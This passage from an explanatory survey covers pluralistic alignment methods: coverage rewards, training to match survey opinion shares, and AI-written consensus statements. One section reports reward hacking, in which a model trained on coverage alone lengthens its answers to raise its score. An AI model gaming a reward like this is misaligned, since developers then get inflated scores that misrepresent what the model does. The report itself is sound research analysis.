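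In training, Fu and colleagues score the first two parts in steps, so that small errors in measuring similarity matter less. Any coverage below 20% earns 0.3, and the reward rises by another 0.3 at each of 20, 40, 60 and 80%. Uniqueness earns 0.3 if every viewpoint is distinct, 0.2 if more than 80% are, and 0.1 if more than 60% are. The example answer gets 1.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.5.

Under these steps, a model gets the full coverage reward for matching 80% of the list, so covering eight out of ten viewpoints earns as much as covering all ten. The model can leave out the viewpoints it finds hardest, which may well be the least familiar ones, without losing any of this reward.

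The reward also doesn't discourage viewpoints that nobody holds. If the example answer gained a sixth line with a bizarre argument that no resident would make, coverage would stay at 4/6, but uniqueness would rise from 4/5 to 5/6 and the total from 1.5 to 1.6. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a system can look more pluralistic just by producing more views, so they want researchers to measure validity alongside coverage.

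The last step turns rewards into training. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the program calculates how far each one is above or below the group's average:

A = (R − average reward) / standard deviation

If four answers earn 2.0, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.0, their values of A are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes every fragment of the first answer more likely and every fragment of the last less likely. It also includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

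This method can only favour something that the model has already written. If none of the four answers mentions disabled drivers, mentioning them can't affect the rewards, so the update doesn't train the model to do it. The supervised examples also matter because they can introduce viewpoints that the model would rarely produce by itself.

### Results on the two kinds of test

Fu and colleagues tested the trained models on 2,000 situations from their cleaned dataset and on the 60 questions in OvertonBench, which uses opinions that people wrote themselves. In the table, "prompted" means the model was given the explicit prompt. Higher scores are better, but the two tests use different scales.

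| Model | Own test, prompted | Own test, trained | OvertonBench, prompted | OvertonBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 34.0 | – | 0.421 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | – | 0.441 | – |

All four trained models beat GPT-5.4, a far larger model, on the researchers' own test. Size made little difference after training, as the smallest and largest of the four scored only 3.3 points apart.

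The trained Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4 both scored about 22% lower in situations with more than ten reference viewpoints than in those with five. Qwen3-8B fell from 57.8 to 44.9 and GPT-5.4 from 44.8 to 35.0. For GPT-5.4, these figures don't support the paper's claim that the trained models handle long reference lists better than the others. The trained models' lead over Modular Pluralism also depends partly on the scoring. With a different inference model and ten reference viewpoints, two of the three rescored trained models were slightly behind it.

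GPT-5.4 also rated the answers for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The trained Qwen3-8B averaged 4.73 out of 5, compared with 4.58 for GPT-5.4's own answers. This suggests that training for coverage didn't make the answers worse to read, but the five criteria don't measure whose views an answer represents.

On OvertonBench, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the trained Qwen3-8B (0.441 vs. 0.428). The gap is small, since fully covering the views on one more question would add 0.017. On the 15 questions about politics and policy, the trained Llama 3.2 3B scored higher than GPT-5.4 (0.387 vs. 0.376), but one more fully covered question there would add 0.067.

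These scores can't be compared with other published results on OvertonBench, because Fu and colleagues changed the judge model's instructions. The original judge estimates whether a person would feel that the whole answer represents their view. The researchers say that this often favours one-sided answers, so their judge checks for at least one clear viewpoint that matches the person's. The new test suits a measure of coverage, but it no longer measures whether people would feel represented by the whole answer. A resident who opposes the closure might find one sentence in their favour and still feel unrepresented.

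### Longer answers as a way to gain reward

Longer answers have more chances of a match, so a model trained for coverage alone can raise its score by writing more. Fu and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen2.5-3B without the uniqueness reward. After about 20 training steps, its answers kept getting longer, while answers from the model trained with that reward settled at a stable length. Fu and colleagues describe this growth as reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way the developer didn't intend.

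They also tried different weights for the two rewards. Each cell gives the result for situations with five reference viewpoints, then for those with ten.

| Weight of coverage to uniqueness | Coverage score | Viewpoints that were distinct |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 53.9 / 42.1 | 91.4% / 89.8% |
| 5 to 1 | 54.6 / 42.3 | 97.7% / 98.0% |
| 3 to 1 | 48.8 / 37.1 | 98.5% / 98.7% |
| 1 to 1 | 43.7 / 32.0 | 99.0% / 99.2% |

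The model trained on coverage alone wrote longer answers but scored slightly lower than the one trained with the 5-to-1 reward. Weighting uniqueness equally with coverage did more harm, lowering coverage by over 10 points. This is probably because a model can avoid repeating itself by listing fewer viewpoints, and an answer with only one viewpoint always gets a perfect uniqueness score.

The uniqueness reward only discourages repeats. A model could still pad an answer with distinct but irrelevant viewpoints, so a builder should also track length and validity during training. Here the summaries stayed short, averaging 314 to 349 tokens (fragments of text), compared with 784 for Modular Pluralism. Those figures leave out the list that the model writes before each summary, so the builder pays to generate more text than the reader sees.

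Accurate matching mattered more than the exact weights. For situations with five reference viewpoints, the score fell from 54.6 to 42.0 without the fine-tuned similarity model, to 39.4 without one-to-one matching, and to 30.1 without either. The same model scored higher than that, 33.2, with the explicit prompt and no training, so a builder who can't measure similarity reliably may be better off with a prompt.

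### Whose viewpoints the reward counts

The main weakness of OP-GRPO is its list of reference viewpoints. GPT-4 wrote the original viewpoints, which the paper calls "human" although people only checked them. Qwen3-14B then added about 4,000 more, by the paper's counts. The same model also flagged duplicate viewpoints and wrote the examples for supervised fine-tuning. The reward therefore trains a model to match two other models' predictions of what people might value. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that the data may be biased towards the values of majority groups.

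The test results fit this concern. Compared with the explicit prompt, training raised scores by 72–115% on the researchers' own test, which uses the same kind of list, but by only 8–27% on OvertonBench, where people supplied the opinions. Percentages on different scales are only roughly comparable, but the difference suggests that much of the improvement comes from learning what these lists tend to contain. The trained models also beat prompted ones when the researchers translated the questions into Chinese, which shows that the training carries over to another language, but not that the answers cover what people in China think.

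The lists also consist of reasons, and several reasons can support the same position. In one published example, about playing video games at work when there is nothing to do, the trained model lists ten viewpoints. Seven favour playing, including happiness, self-care, autonomy and a right to leisure, and three are against it. If those ten were the reference list, an answer that gave only the seven arguments in favour would have 70% coverage, despite omitting the opposing position entirely. The model's answer also doesn't include how many people hold each view.

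A better list would start from what people have said. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) combines arguments from Kialo, a website for structured debates, with discussions on Reddit. The collection is meant for testing models, but developers could use similar material as reference viewpoints for training. However, people who argue online don't represent the public. Wu and Bodhwani recommend recording who proposed each viewpoint and who judged it defensible, and looking for views that models rarely produce.

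The list could be replaced without changing the rest of OP-GRPO. A builder would probably group the reasons by position and give some of the coverage reward for including every position. In the city centre example, an answer would then need at least one reason for each of the three positions before it earned credit for a second reason for any of them.

### Using consistent examples instead of training

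Another approach is to show a model examples of a group's views in the prompt. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, use a base model to work out those examples. They start with a set of survey questions and random answers for a member of the group, such as a Republican. A search program then changes the answers one at a time, looking for the set in which the base model can most easily predict each answer from the others. If the model predicts that people who want lower taxes will oppose a new welfare programme, the search will tend to put those two answers together. The finished set goes into the prompt of a chat model, which answers new questions as a member of the group.

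With Llama 3.1 70B, these examples worked about as well as examples with real majority answers.

| Test | Examples inferred by the model | Examples with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| National opinion (GlobalOpinionQA) | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| Opinion by US party (OpinionQA) | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Replies suited to a type of user | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Written answers to political questions (OvertonBench) | 4.29 out of 5 | 4.44 out of 5 |

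The examples' consistency mattered separately from their accuracy. The researchers also made sets of examples that were just as accurate but less consistent with each other. These sets scored about 8 points lower on the two opinion surveys, and on national opinion they were no better than giving no examples.

The method is risky because real people's opinions are often less consistent than a model predicts. It produced significant gains on OpinionQA for Democrats and Republicans but not for independents, who may combine views from both parties. It made no significant difference for Nigeria or Russia, and it lowered accuracy for Brazil. The small model OLMo-3-7B did worse with the examples than without them on three of the four tests.

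Mahbub and colleagues aim for steerable pluralism. Even on OvertonBench, they scored how well each answer represented one political group, not how many viewpoints it covered. To get an Overton answer, a builder would have to generate one answer per group and merge them, which risks losing viewpoints. The separate answers could also serve as supervised examples or reference viewpoints for a method like OP-GRPO, although a model would again have written the list of viewpoints.

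A little human input can correct some of the errors. For the three countries with the worst results, the researchers supplied real survey answers to the four questions on which the model was least certain, then ran the search again. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points to 70%. When they supplied answers to four randomly chosen questions instead, it reached only 42%.

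## Training a model to match the shares of opinion in a population

An Overton answer can include every viewpoint on a question without showing what share of people hold each one. If a survey has measured those shares for similar questions, a developer can train a model directly on them.

### How a survey result becomes a training target

The prompt contains a survey question, its lettered options and usually the name of a group or country. The model computes a raw score zᵢ for each letter, and a program turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

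qᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the survey's shares p and the model's shares q:

loss = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

A cruder method treats the most common answer as the only correct one, so the loss is −log q for that answer. Take the residents' 50/30/20 split on closing the city centre to cars, and two models that make different predictions:

| Model's prediction | Total variation | Loss against the survey's shares | Loss against the majority answer |
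|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 69 / 30 / 1 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

For the 70/20/10 model, the loss against the shares is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.09. The other model is slightly closer by total variation, but its loss is almost five times as large because it gives only 1% to an answer that 20% of residents chose. If the models are trained on the majority answer instead, the loss barely distinguishes them and is lowest for a prediction of 100/0/0.

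Each training step changes the raw scores in proportion to pᵢ − qᵢ. For the 70/20/10 model, the step lowers the score for "yes" by 0.2 and raises the scores for the other two answers by 0.1 each. If the target were the majority answer, the same step would raise the score for "yes" by 0.3 and lower the others.

### Training on survey shares

Suh and colleagues used this loss to fine-tune four base models on the main part of SubPOP, which has 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel and the answers of 22 US groups. They tested the models on OpinionQA, which covers other topics, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers (lower is better).

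| Model | OpinionQA, best prompt | OpinionQA, trained | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Equal share for every option | 0.178 | – | 0.208 | – |
| New sample of people | 0.031 | – | 0.033 | – |

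Training reduced the distance by 32–42%. The smallest Llama barely beat an equal split before training, but afterwards it did better than the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The trained models' errors are still about three times as large as those a new sample of respondents would produce. More training data would reduce them only slowly. A quarter of the training set gave 72–78% of the improvement, and the researchers estimate that Mistral would need 25 times as much data as they had to reach a distance of 0.07.

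Modular Pluralism scored 0.285 on OpinionQA, far worse than giving every answer an equal share, although it reduced errors in naming the most common answer from 73% to 56%. A system can therefore get better at identifying the most common answer while still estimating the shares of opinion badly.

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the same loss to countries' answers to the World Values Survey. They trained seven models on 150 questions and 46 countries, then tested them on other countries, other questions, or both. Averaged over the seven models, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real answers fell from 0.29 to 0.18.

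When the researchers put the wrong country's name in the prompts, the trained models' divergence was 0.21, so about three quarters of the improvement remained. This suggests the models learned mostly how people in general answer such questions, and less about particular countries. Their predictions also varied less between countries than real answers do.

### Keeping minority opinions in written answers

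These methods produce percentages for lettered options, but a chatbot writes text. Developers usually train it on preferences between texts, and DPO, a common way to do this, enlarges the gap between two answers just as RLHF does. Suppose 80% of raters prefer an answer that supports some form of closure and 20% prefer one that opposes it. The best-fitting rewards differ by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. With β at 10, a common setting, the odds of the majority's answer rise by a factor of about a million. The model will almost never write the minority's answer, even though it has fitted the 80/20 split exactly.

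Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, watched this happen in two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B. During DPO training, the models increasingly favoured the majority's answers and moved further away from the minority's. The researchers' alternative, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), separates the choice of opinion from the wording:

P(y | x) = Σ P(b | x) P(y | b, x)

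Given a question x, the model first writes an opinion label b, such as "very bad job", and then an answer y that argues for it. One part of the loss moves each label's probability towards that opinion's share in the survey. The other part is ordinary DPO, except that it compares only answers that follow the same label. Supporters' and opponents' preferences no longer conflict, because they apply to answers with different labels.

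GPT-3.5 turned GlobalOpinionQA questions into short dialogues for the training data. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance between Pythia's labels and the real shares of opinion.

| Country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

GDPO also came closest to the real distribution of ratings when the models wrote Amazon film reviews. In one example about the European Union's response to climate change, the GDPO model wrote an answer expressing the view of the 8% who thought the EU had done a very bad job. This is only one sampled answer, so the averages in the table are better evidence.

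GPT-4o judged that only 57–59% of Pythia's answers expressed the opinion in their own label after GDPO. The other two kinds of training did worse. Because users read the text, a builder should sort finished answers by viewpoint and compare those shares with the survey. Each model also represents only one country, and the method needs data in which people's opinions are explicit.

### Several reward models instead of one

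Often a builder has only comparisons between answers, with no record of who made them. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a small set of them, each with a weight αⱼ. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the total weight of the reward models that prefer y₁ equals the share of raters who do:

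Σ αⱼ · 1[rⱼ(y₁) > rⱼ(y₂)] = share of raters who prefer y₁

The symbol 1[...] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The builder fine-tunes one language model for each reward model. Standard training would reduce an 80/20 split to one score per answer. This method keeps 20% of the weight on reward models that score the minority's preferred answer higher.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally intractable in general, but the researchers prove that a small set can come close. The number of models needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. In practice, they add reward models one at a time, training each on the error that remains. The resulting sets had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward model. Estimating the share of raters who prefer each answer in a pair requires several ratings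 of that pair, which many preference datasets lack.

Matching every pair does not guarantee that every favourite survives. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many populations can produce the same pairwise shares. Here are two such populations for the question about the city centre:

| Ranking, best to worst | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, exemptions, no | 50% | 30% |
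| Exemptions, yes, no | 30% | 30% |
| No, exemptions, yes | 20% | 0% |
| Yes, no, exemptions | 0% | 20% |
| Exemptions, no, yes | 0% | 20% |

In both populations, half prefer "yes" to "exemptions", and 80% prefer each of those to "no". But in population 2, nobody ranks "no" first. If the real residents match population 1 but training produces a set of models that matches population 2, the set is still perfectly calibrated. Yet if each model gives its top-ranked answer, half the answers will be "yes", half will be "exemptions", and none will be "no".

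Another theorem by Halpern and colleagues shows that removing outliers does limited damage to calibration. Outliers are reward models that disagree with raters far more than the best one does, and the aim of removing them is to exclude extreme views. But with the lowest cut-off the theorem allows, the outliers in population 1 would include the reward model for the 20% who want no closure, because its average disagreement with residents is 70%, more than twice the best model's 30%. A builder should therefore check whose views an outlier represents before removing it.

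### Learning from individual answers

Surveys have measured the shares of opinion on only some questions. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on individual answers rather than shares, and uses other tasks as well as surveys. Its collection has over 90 tasks from more than 40 sources, including people's opinions, ratings of chatbots, poems and random numbers.

Each training example contains a description of the task followed by many answers in random order. Training computes the loss only on the answers, not on the description or the questions. The model has only the description to help it predict the first answer, so it does best by giving each possible answer a probability that matches how often that answer occurs. For later answers, it can also use the earlier ones. If the first ten are from residents who oppose closure, it should raise its estimate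 of the share who do.

The researchers trained Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 with Spectrum Tuning and compared them with the base and chat versions on seven datasets from sources outside the training data. In 21 comparisons with the base models, the trained models' shares were closer to the target in 10, about as close in 10 and further away in one. On GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen–Shannon divergence for Gemma, where lower is closer, was 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning, 0.094 for the base model and 0.270 for the chat model. The gain over the base model is small, but base models put only about half their probability on valid options, compared with over 90% after Spectrum Tuning.

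Chat training also made models worse at adapting to examples of people's answers. Accuracy fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and rose in 7. Spectrum Tuning largely keeps the base model's ability to adapt, but the trained models did worse than chat models on standard tests of ability and often ignored instructions such as a word limit. The researchers suggest that a builder may need one model to give the best answer and another to match a range of answers.

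### Three ways to read out a model's shares

The survey methods measure a model's opinion by the probabilities it assigns to the option letters. A builder can also ask the model for a long series of answers and count them, or ask it to state percentages. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares all three methods. Models were asked to answer for particular groups on questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, and on how likely people were to read each of 235 books. The table gives the average total variation between the models' answers and real answers. The paper reports no token probabilities for Claude Opus.

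| Model | Token probabilities | Series of 30 answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Opus | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |

These chat models' token probabilities were less accurate than an equal split, which would score 0.363. Part of the error in the series is unavoidable, because even 30 random draws from the real shares would be off by 0.115.

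A test with a biased coin shows that missing knowledge isn't the only cause. The researchers told a model how often the coin landed on heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it gave to "heads" and "tails" were far from the figure in the prompt, but the percentages it stated and the series of flips it generated were much closer.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes the same three methods and the same problem of token probabilities concentrating on a few answers. The models in the table are from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes of the gaps may have changed.

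Asking a model to state percentages doesn't always work best. Suh and colleagues gave four base models five example questions with real shares, then asked for percentages on OpinionQA. All four did worse than with their best simple prompt. Even good stated percentages may not be accurate enough to replace a survey. On the US opinion and book questions, GPT-4 was off by 0.204 on average, compared with 0.250 for people guessing a group's answers.

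Researchers who claim that a model "matches public opinion" need to say how they measured its opinion. If users will see sampled text, testing the percentages the model states does not show whether that text matches public opinion.

### New questions, groups and formats

Training on some groups seems to carry over well to others. SubPOP's training data had no age groups. For age groups in OpinionQA, training still closed about 45% of the gap between the prompted model and a new sample of people, compared with 47% for groups in the training data. The trained model's answers also differed between new groups. After training on only two levels of education, its answers were more alike for neighbouring levels than for distant ones, as in real survey answers.

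New questions are often harder than new countries. For Cao and colleagues' Llama 3 8B chat model, the divergence was 0.11–0.12 for new countries on familiar questions, but about 0.22 for new questions. Their three Qwen models didn't show the same clear difference. Wu and colleagues retrained the method on GlobalOpinionQA to compare it with Demographic Pluralism, which needs no training on opinion data. The retrained method's results on new questions depended heavily on the starting model. Compared with naming the country, it reduced the distance from 0.327 to 0.217 with Mistral-7B but increased it from 0.394 to 0.539 with Qwen2.5-7B.

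*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) examines what else changes when a model learns to match the shares of opinion in a survey. Jo fine-tuned a small chat model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 70% of OpinionQA's questions, and the average Wasserstein distance on questions it had not seen fell from 0.22 to 0.13.

Jo achieved more than half of that gain without training by raising the temperature, the number that divides every raw score. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. At a temperature of 2, for example, a prediction of 90/9/1 becomes about 70/22/7. The best single temperature reduced the distance to 0.17. But temperature can't change the order of the answers, so it can't correct a model that ranks the wrong answer first.

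Jo also trained on one topic at a time, and the model nearly always improved on the other topics too. Some of the largest gains were on questions about trust in institutions after training on politics or COVID-19. Related topics seem to help most, so a builder should test on topics far from the training data.

After training on OpinionQA, the model did worse on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, perhaps because it had learned to spread probability across the answer letters. Its free-text answers did not clearly change, even on questions about the death penalty and universal healthcare. This was an informal check of one small model, but it suggests that training a model to match opinion shares over answer letters may not change the text a user sees.

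Jo also tried short written answers, using questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as "Besides books, name something people read." Total variation on new questions fell by only 0.07, to 0.67, and the model still gave no answer that matched the survey for a fifth of them. The model also cut off about one in three short stories and told jokes without the punchline, probably because it had learned to stop early.

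A builder can avoid such side effects by correcting the model's output instead of changing the model. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) fits a regression that predicts the real share for an option from the share the model gives it, then rescales the predictions to add up to 1. Across 15 models, three surveys and three ways of reading shares from a model, this correction improved the match with real shares on held-out questions in 95% of settings, by an average of 16.3 points on a 100-point scale. One to ten questions with known shares were often enough to fit the regression.

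The average may overstate how useful the method is. For the five main models, scores for stated percentages rose only from about 80 to 85. Scores for the other two methods rose from about 65 to 85, but those methods started from five answers per question, so a share could only be a multiple of 20%, and any smoothing would help.

The regression also doesn't use the wording of the options, so if the model gives 20% to both "yes, with exemptions" and "no", both get the same corrected share, whatever residents think. Accuracy tended to improve for groups that the models had matched poorly, but it fell for some they had matched well. With stated percentages, the average score rose from 74 to 85 for Central America and Mexico but fell from 86 to 83 for Australia and New Zealand. Kambhatla and colleagues found few significant differences for individual groups, whose samples were small.

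### A small distance can hide an erased minority

Suppose the real shares are 70/20/10. One model predicts 70/30/0 and another predicts 60/30/10.

| | 70 / 30 / 0 | 60 / 30 / 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wasserstein distance, in steps between options | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance (base 2) | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Kullback–Leibler loss | Infinite | 0.03 |

Wasserstein distance, like total variation, gives the same score to the 70/30/0 model, which leaves out the answer held by a tenth of the population, as to a model that keeps all three answers. A total variation of 0.10 is less than half the error of the best stated percentages in Meister and colleagues' comparison, so a builder might consider this an excellent result. Averaging over hundreds of questions makes the missing group even harder to notice.

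The training loss penalises missing answers, but a builder who chooses between finished models by Wasserstein distance, as Suh et al. and Jo measure it, loses that protection. The builder therefore still needs the separate check for missing answers that Wu and Bodhwani recommend.

A simple check is to list every option whose real share is clearly above sampling error and flag those to which the model gives less than half that share. If the builder estimates the model's shares from sampled text, they also need enough samples, because even a model that matches the population perfectly has a 59% chance of never giving an answer held by 10% of people in five tries, and a 4% chance in 30.

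### One sampled answer or stated shares

Giving each user one sampled answer is still an odd way to advise people, even if the model matches the city's shares of opinion perfectly. If the shares are 50/30/20, a resident who asks three times has only an 18% chance of seeing all three positions. The resident would have to ask 14 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the view of the opponents, who make up the 20%. A single answer also doesn't show whether half the city or a fifth of it holds that view.

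This objection applies to sampling one answer, not to learning the shares. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use their set of models. A system can sample one model according to its weight, which they recommend mainly for creative work such as stories and images. It can choose the model that fits the user's stated preference. Or it can query every model and either show all the answers or merge them into one. When an unknown user asks for advice on a contested question, showing or merging the answers makes more sense, and the weights can provide the shares of opinion.

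Stating the shares in words gives every user the same information. Meister and colleagues found that it was also more accurate for the chat models they tested. The error was 9–44% larger when a model produced a series of answers than when it stated percentages. Even for simulating a survey, they suggest having such a model state the percentages and a separate program draw the answers.

Their comparison measures accuracy against surveys, not whether readers understand or trust the figures. Unlike a single sampled opinion, stated figures can also mislead by looking like a poll result. GPT-4's average error of 0.23 could turn a 50/30/20 split into 73/17/10, halving the opposition. If a relevant survey exists, the answer should quote it with its date and population. Otherwise, it should call the figures a model's estimate. These estimates need the same test on similar questions that figures from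 personas do.

A developer could also combine the two approaches. With GDPO, a program can read the probability of each opinion label before the model writes any text. The program could display these probabilities as the shares of opinion, then have the model write a short case for each opinion, including the least common one.

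## Writing one statement that people who disagree can accept

A council may know that 50% of residents want the city centre closed to cars, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no closure, and still not know what to propose. A language model can write dozens of possible consensus statements in seconds. Predicting which ones a particular group would accept is harder, and so is deciding what to do when every statement leaves somebody unhappy.

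### From written opinions to a chosen statement

Most later systems build on a method from Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. It has five steps:

1. **Collect opinions.** The members of a small group each write a short paragraph on a question such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?"
2. **Write candidates.** A language model reads the question and the opinions and writes 16 possible statements. The order of the opinions changes each time, which makes the candidates more varied.
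3. **Predict agreement.** A reward model reads the question, one member's opinion and one candidate, and returns a score for how much that member would agree with it.
4. **Combine the scores.** A social welfare function turns the members' scores for a candidate into one score for the group.
5. **Select.** The group sees the candidate with the highest group score.

For five people, the third step produces 80 scores. Unlike the reward model in standard RLHF, this one takes the person's opinion as input, so it can score the same text high for a cyclist and low for a shopkeeper.

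Both models started as Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Participants rated their agreement with each statement and its quality on seven-point scales. The researchers fine-tuned the writing model on statements with high quality ratings, regardless of agreement, so that it would keep producing different stances. They trained the reward model on about 10,400 pairs of statements that the same person had rated more than one point apart.

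The participants were 3,211 people in the UK. Chinchilla generated the questions, which were about British public affairs. The researchers removed any that seemed likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views, so the results don't cover the most heated subjects.

### How much weight a dissenter gets

Bakker and colleagues use a family of social welfare functions with one adjustable number, α:

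W(u₁, …, uₙ) = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is person i's predicted agreement and n is the size of the group. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average, or utilitarian rule. Raising α gives more weight to people with low scores. When α is 1, the formula is undefined and W is instead the geometric mean (the nth root of the scores multiplied together). When α is 2, W is the harmonic mean. As α approaches infinity, W approaches the lowest score in the group. Philosophers associate this rule with John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how the worst-off fare under them.

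Suppose three residents would rate three statements about the city centre as follows, where 7 means "strongly agree", 4 is neutral and 1 means "strongly disagree". The highest value in each column is in bold.

| Statement | Scores | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 7, 7, 3 | **5.67** | **5.28** | 4.85 | 3 |
| S2 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | **5** |
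| S3 | 6, 6, 4 | 5.33 | 5.24 | **5.14** | 4 |

The average picks S1, which two residents love and the third somewhat opposes. The minimum picks S2, which everyone supports only mildly. The harmonic mean picks S3, which gets a little less enthusiasm than S1 but brings the third resident up to neutral. The right choice depends on what the statement is for. If the plan will fail unless everyone cooperates, the minimum makes sense, but it also gives the most control to whoever is hardest to please.

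MaxMin-RLHF uses the minimum reward across groups for training instead of selection. It estimates a separate reward model for each group of raters, then trains the language model to raise the expected reward of whichever group has the lowest.

All these rules compare one person's score with another's, which Bakker and colleagues assume is possible. Even the average treats a one-point gain for one resident as offsetting a one-point loss for another. This assumption is doubtful, especially for the rules that give extra weight to low scores, because the reward model learned only from pairs of statements rated by the same person. Adding 2 to all of one person's scores would fit the training data equally well. If the third resident's scores in the table were all 2 points higher, the average would still pick S1, but the minimum would switch from S2 to S3.

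### How the statements did with real groups

The researchers compared the full system, using the average, with three simpler versions: the fine-tuned writing model without the selection step, and Chinchilla with only a prompt, either with or without examples of earlier statements. Groups preferred the full system's statements to those of the prompted models more than 70% of the time. In a separate test of model size, they did so 80–82% of the time, and a fine-tuned model with only 1.4 billion parameters beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter model about three times out of four.

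Selection helped less than fine-tuning, but its effect was clearest where people disagreed. On about half the questions, at least one member of the group initially took the opposite side from the rest. On those questions, the full system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with 41% of the time, compared with 32% for the fine-tuned model without selection and 32–34% for the prompted models.

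People also preferred the best of the system's statements to the best of the other members' opinions 65% of the time. This was a fairly easy test for the system, because the members hadn't written their opinions to win agreement.

A model might score well by writing vague statements that anyone would accept. To test for this, the researchers left one or two of the five opinions out of the input without telling the group. On the seven-point scale, the people left out agreed with the statements 0.47 points less than the people included, but they rated the statements' quality about the same. This is good evidence that the statements reflected what the members had written.

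Changing the welfare function had almost no effect. Bakker and colleagues tested the average, the geometric mean and the minimum on real groups, and no rule produced its intended result. The only reliable difference was that selecting by the average left the least satisfied member happier than selecting by the minimum, which was meant to help that member most. They suggest that their method already raises the lowest scores when it uses the average. Difficulty comparing scores between people may also have contributed. A builder who sets α to protect dissenters should therefore check with real people that it does.

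The averages also hide some poor statements. When one group discussed whether the government should subsidise house prices, four members supported subsidies, at least under some conditions, and one was firmly opposed. The selected statement repeated one supporter's paragraph almost word for word and left out the opponent's reasons.

### The Habermas Machine

Several of the same researchers went on to build the Habermas Machine, a better-known system from Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how people reach understanding through discussion. Tessler explains in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* that the system aims to produce a "group statement" that the people in a discussion would endorse together. Its designers describe it and discuss its place in democracy in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler,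 Evans and colleagues, 2026).

The machine replaces the social welfare function with a simulated election. A reward model predicts how much each person would agree with each of perhaps 32 candidate statements. The system keeps only the order of each person's scores, treats it as a ranked ballot, and counts the ballots by the Schulze method.

This method compares every pair of statements and counts how many people prefer each one. A statement that beats all the others wins, which the Borda count doesn't guarantee. Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose seven residents prefer A to B by 5 to 2, B to C by 5 to 2, and C to A by 4 to 3. The method then looks at chains of wins, and a chain's strength is the number of votes for the weakest win in it. The chain from A to C through B has a strength of 5, and C's win over A has a strength of 4, so A finishes ahead of C. A also finishes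 ahead of B, because A's win over B has a strength of 5 and the chain from B to A through C has a strength of 4, so A wins.

Rankings avoid the problem of comparing scores, and Tessler and colleagues point out that rankings also limit the advantage of overstating a preference. If the third resident in the earlier table pretended to hate S1 and lowered its score from 3 to 1, the statement with the highest average would change from S1 to S3. The Schulze result would stay the same, because the resident's ranking would not change. But it would also stay the same if the resident really did hate S1, which would still win by two votes to one.

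After writing their opinions, the members of a group rank several of the machine's statements and see which one wins. They write critiques of the winner, and the machine uses these, along with the opinions and the winning statement, to write revised statements. The members rank the revised statements, then choose between the first winner and the new one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question, and the members never talk to each other.

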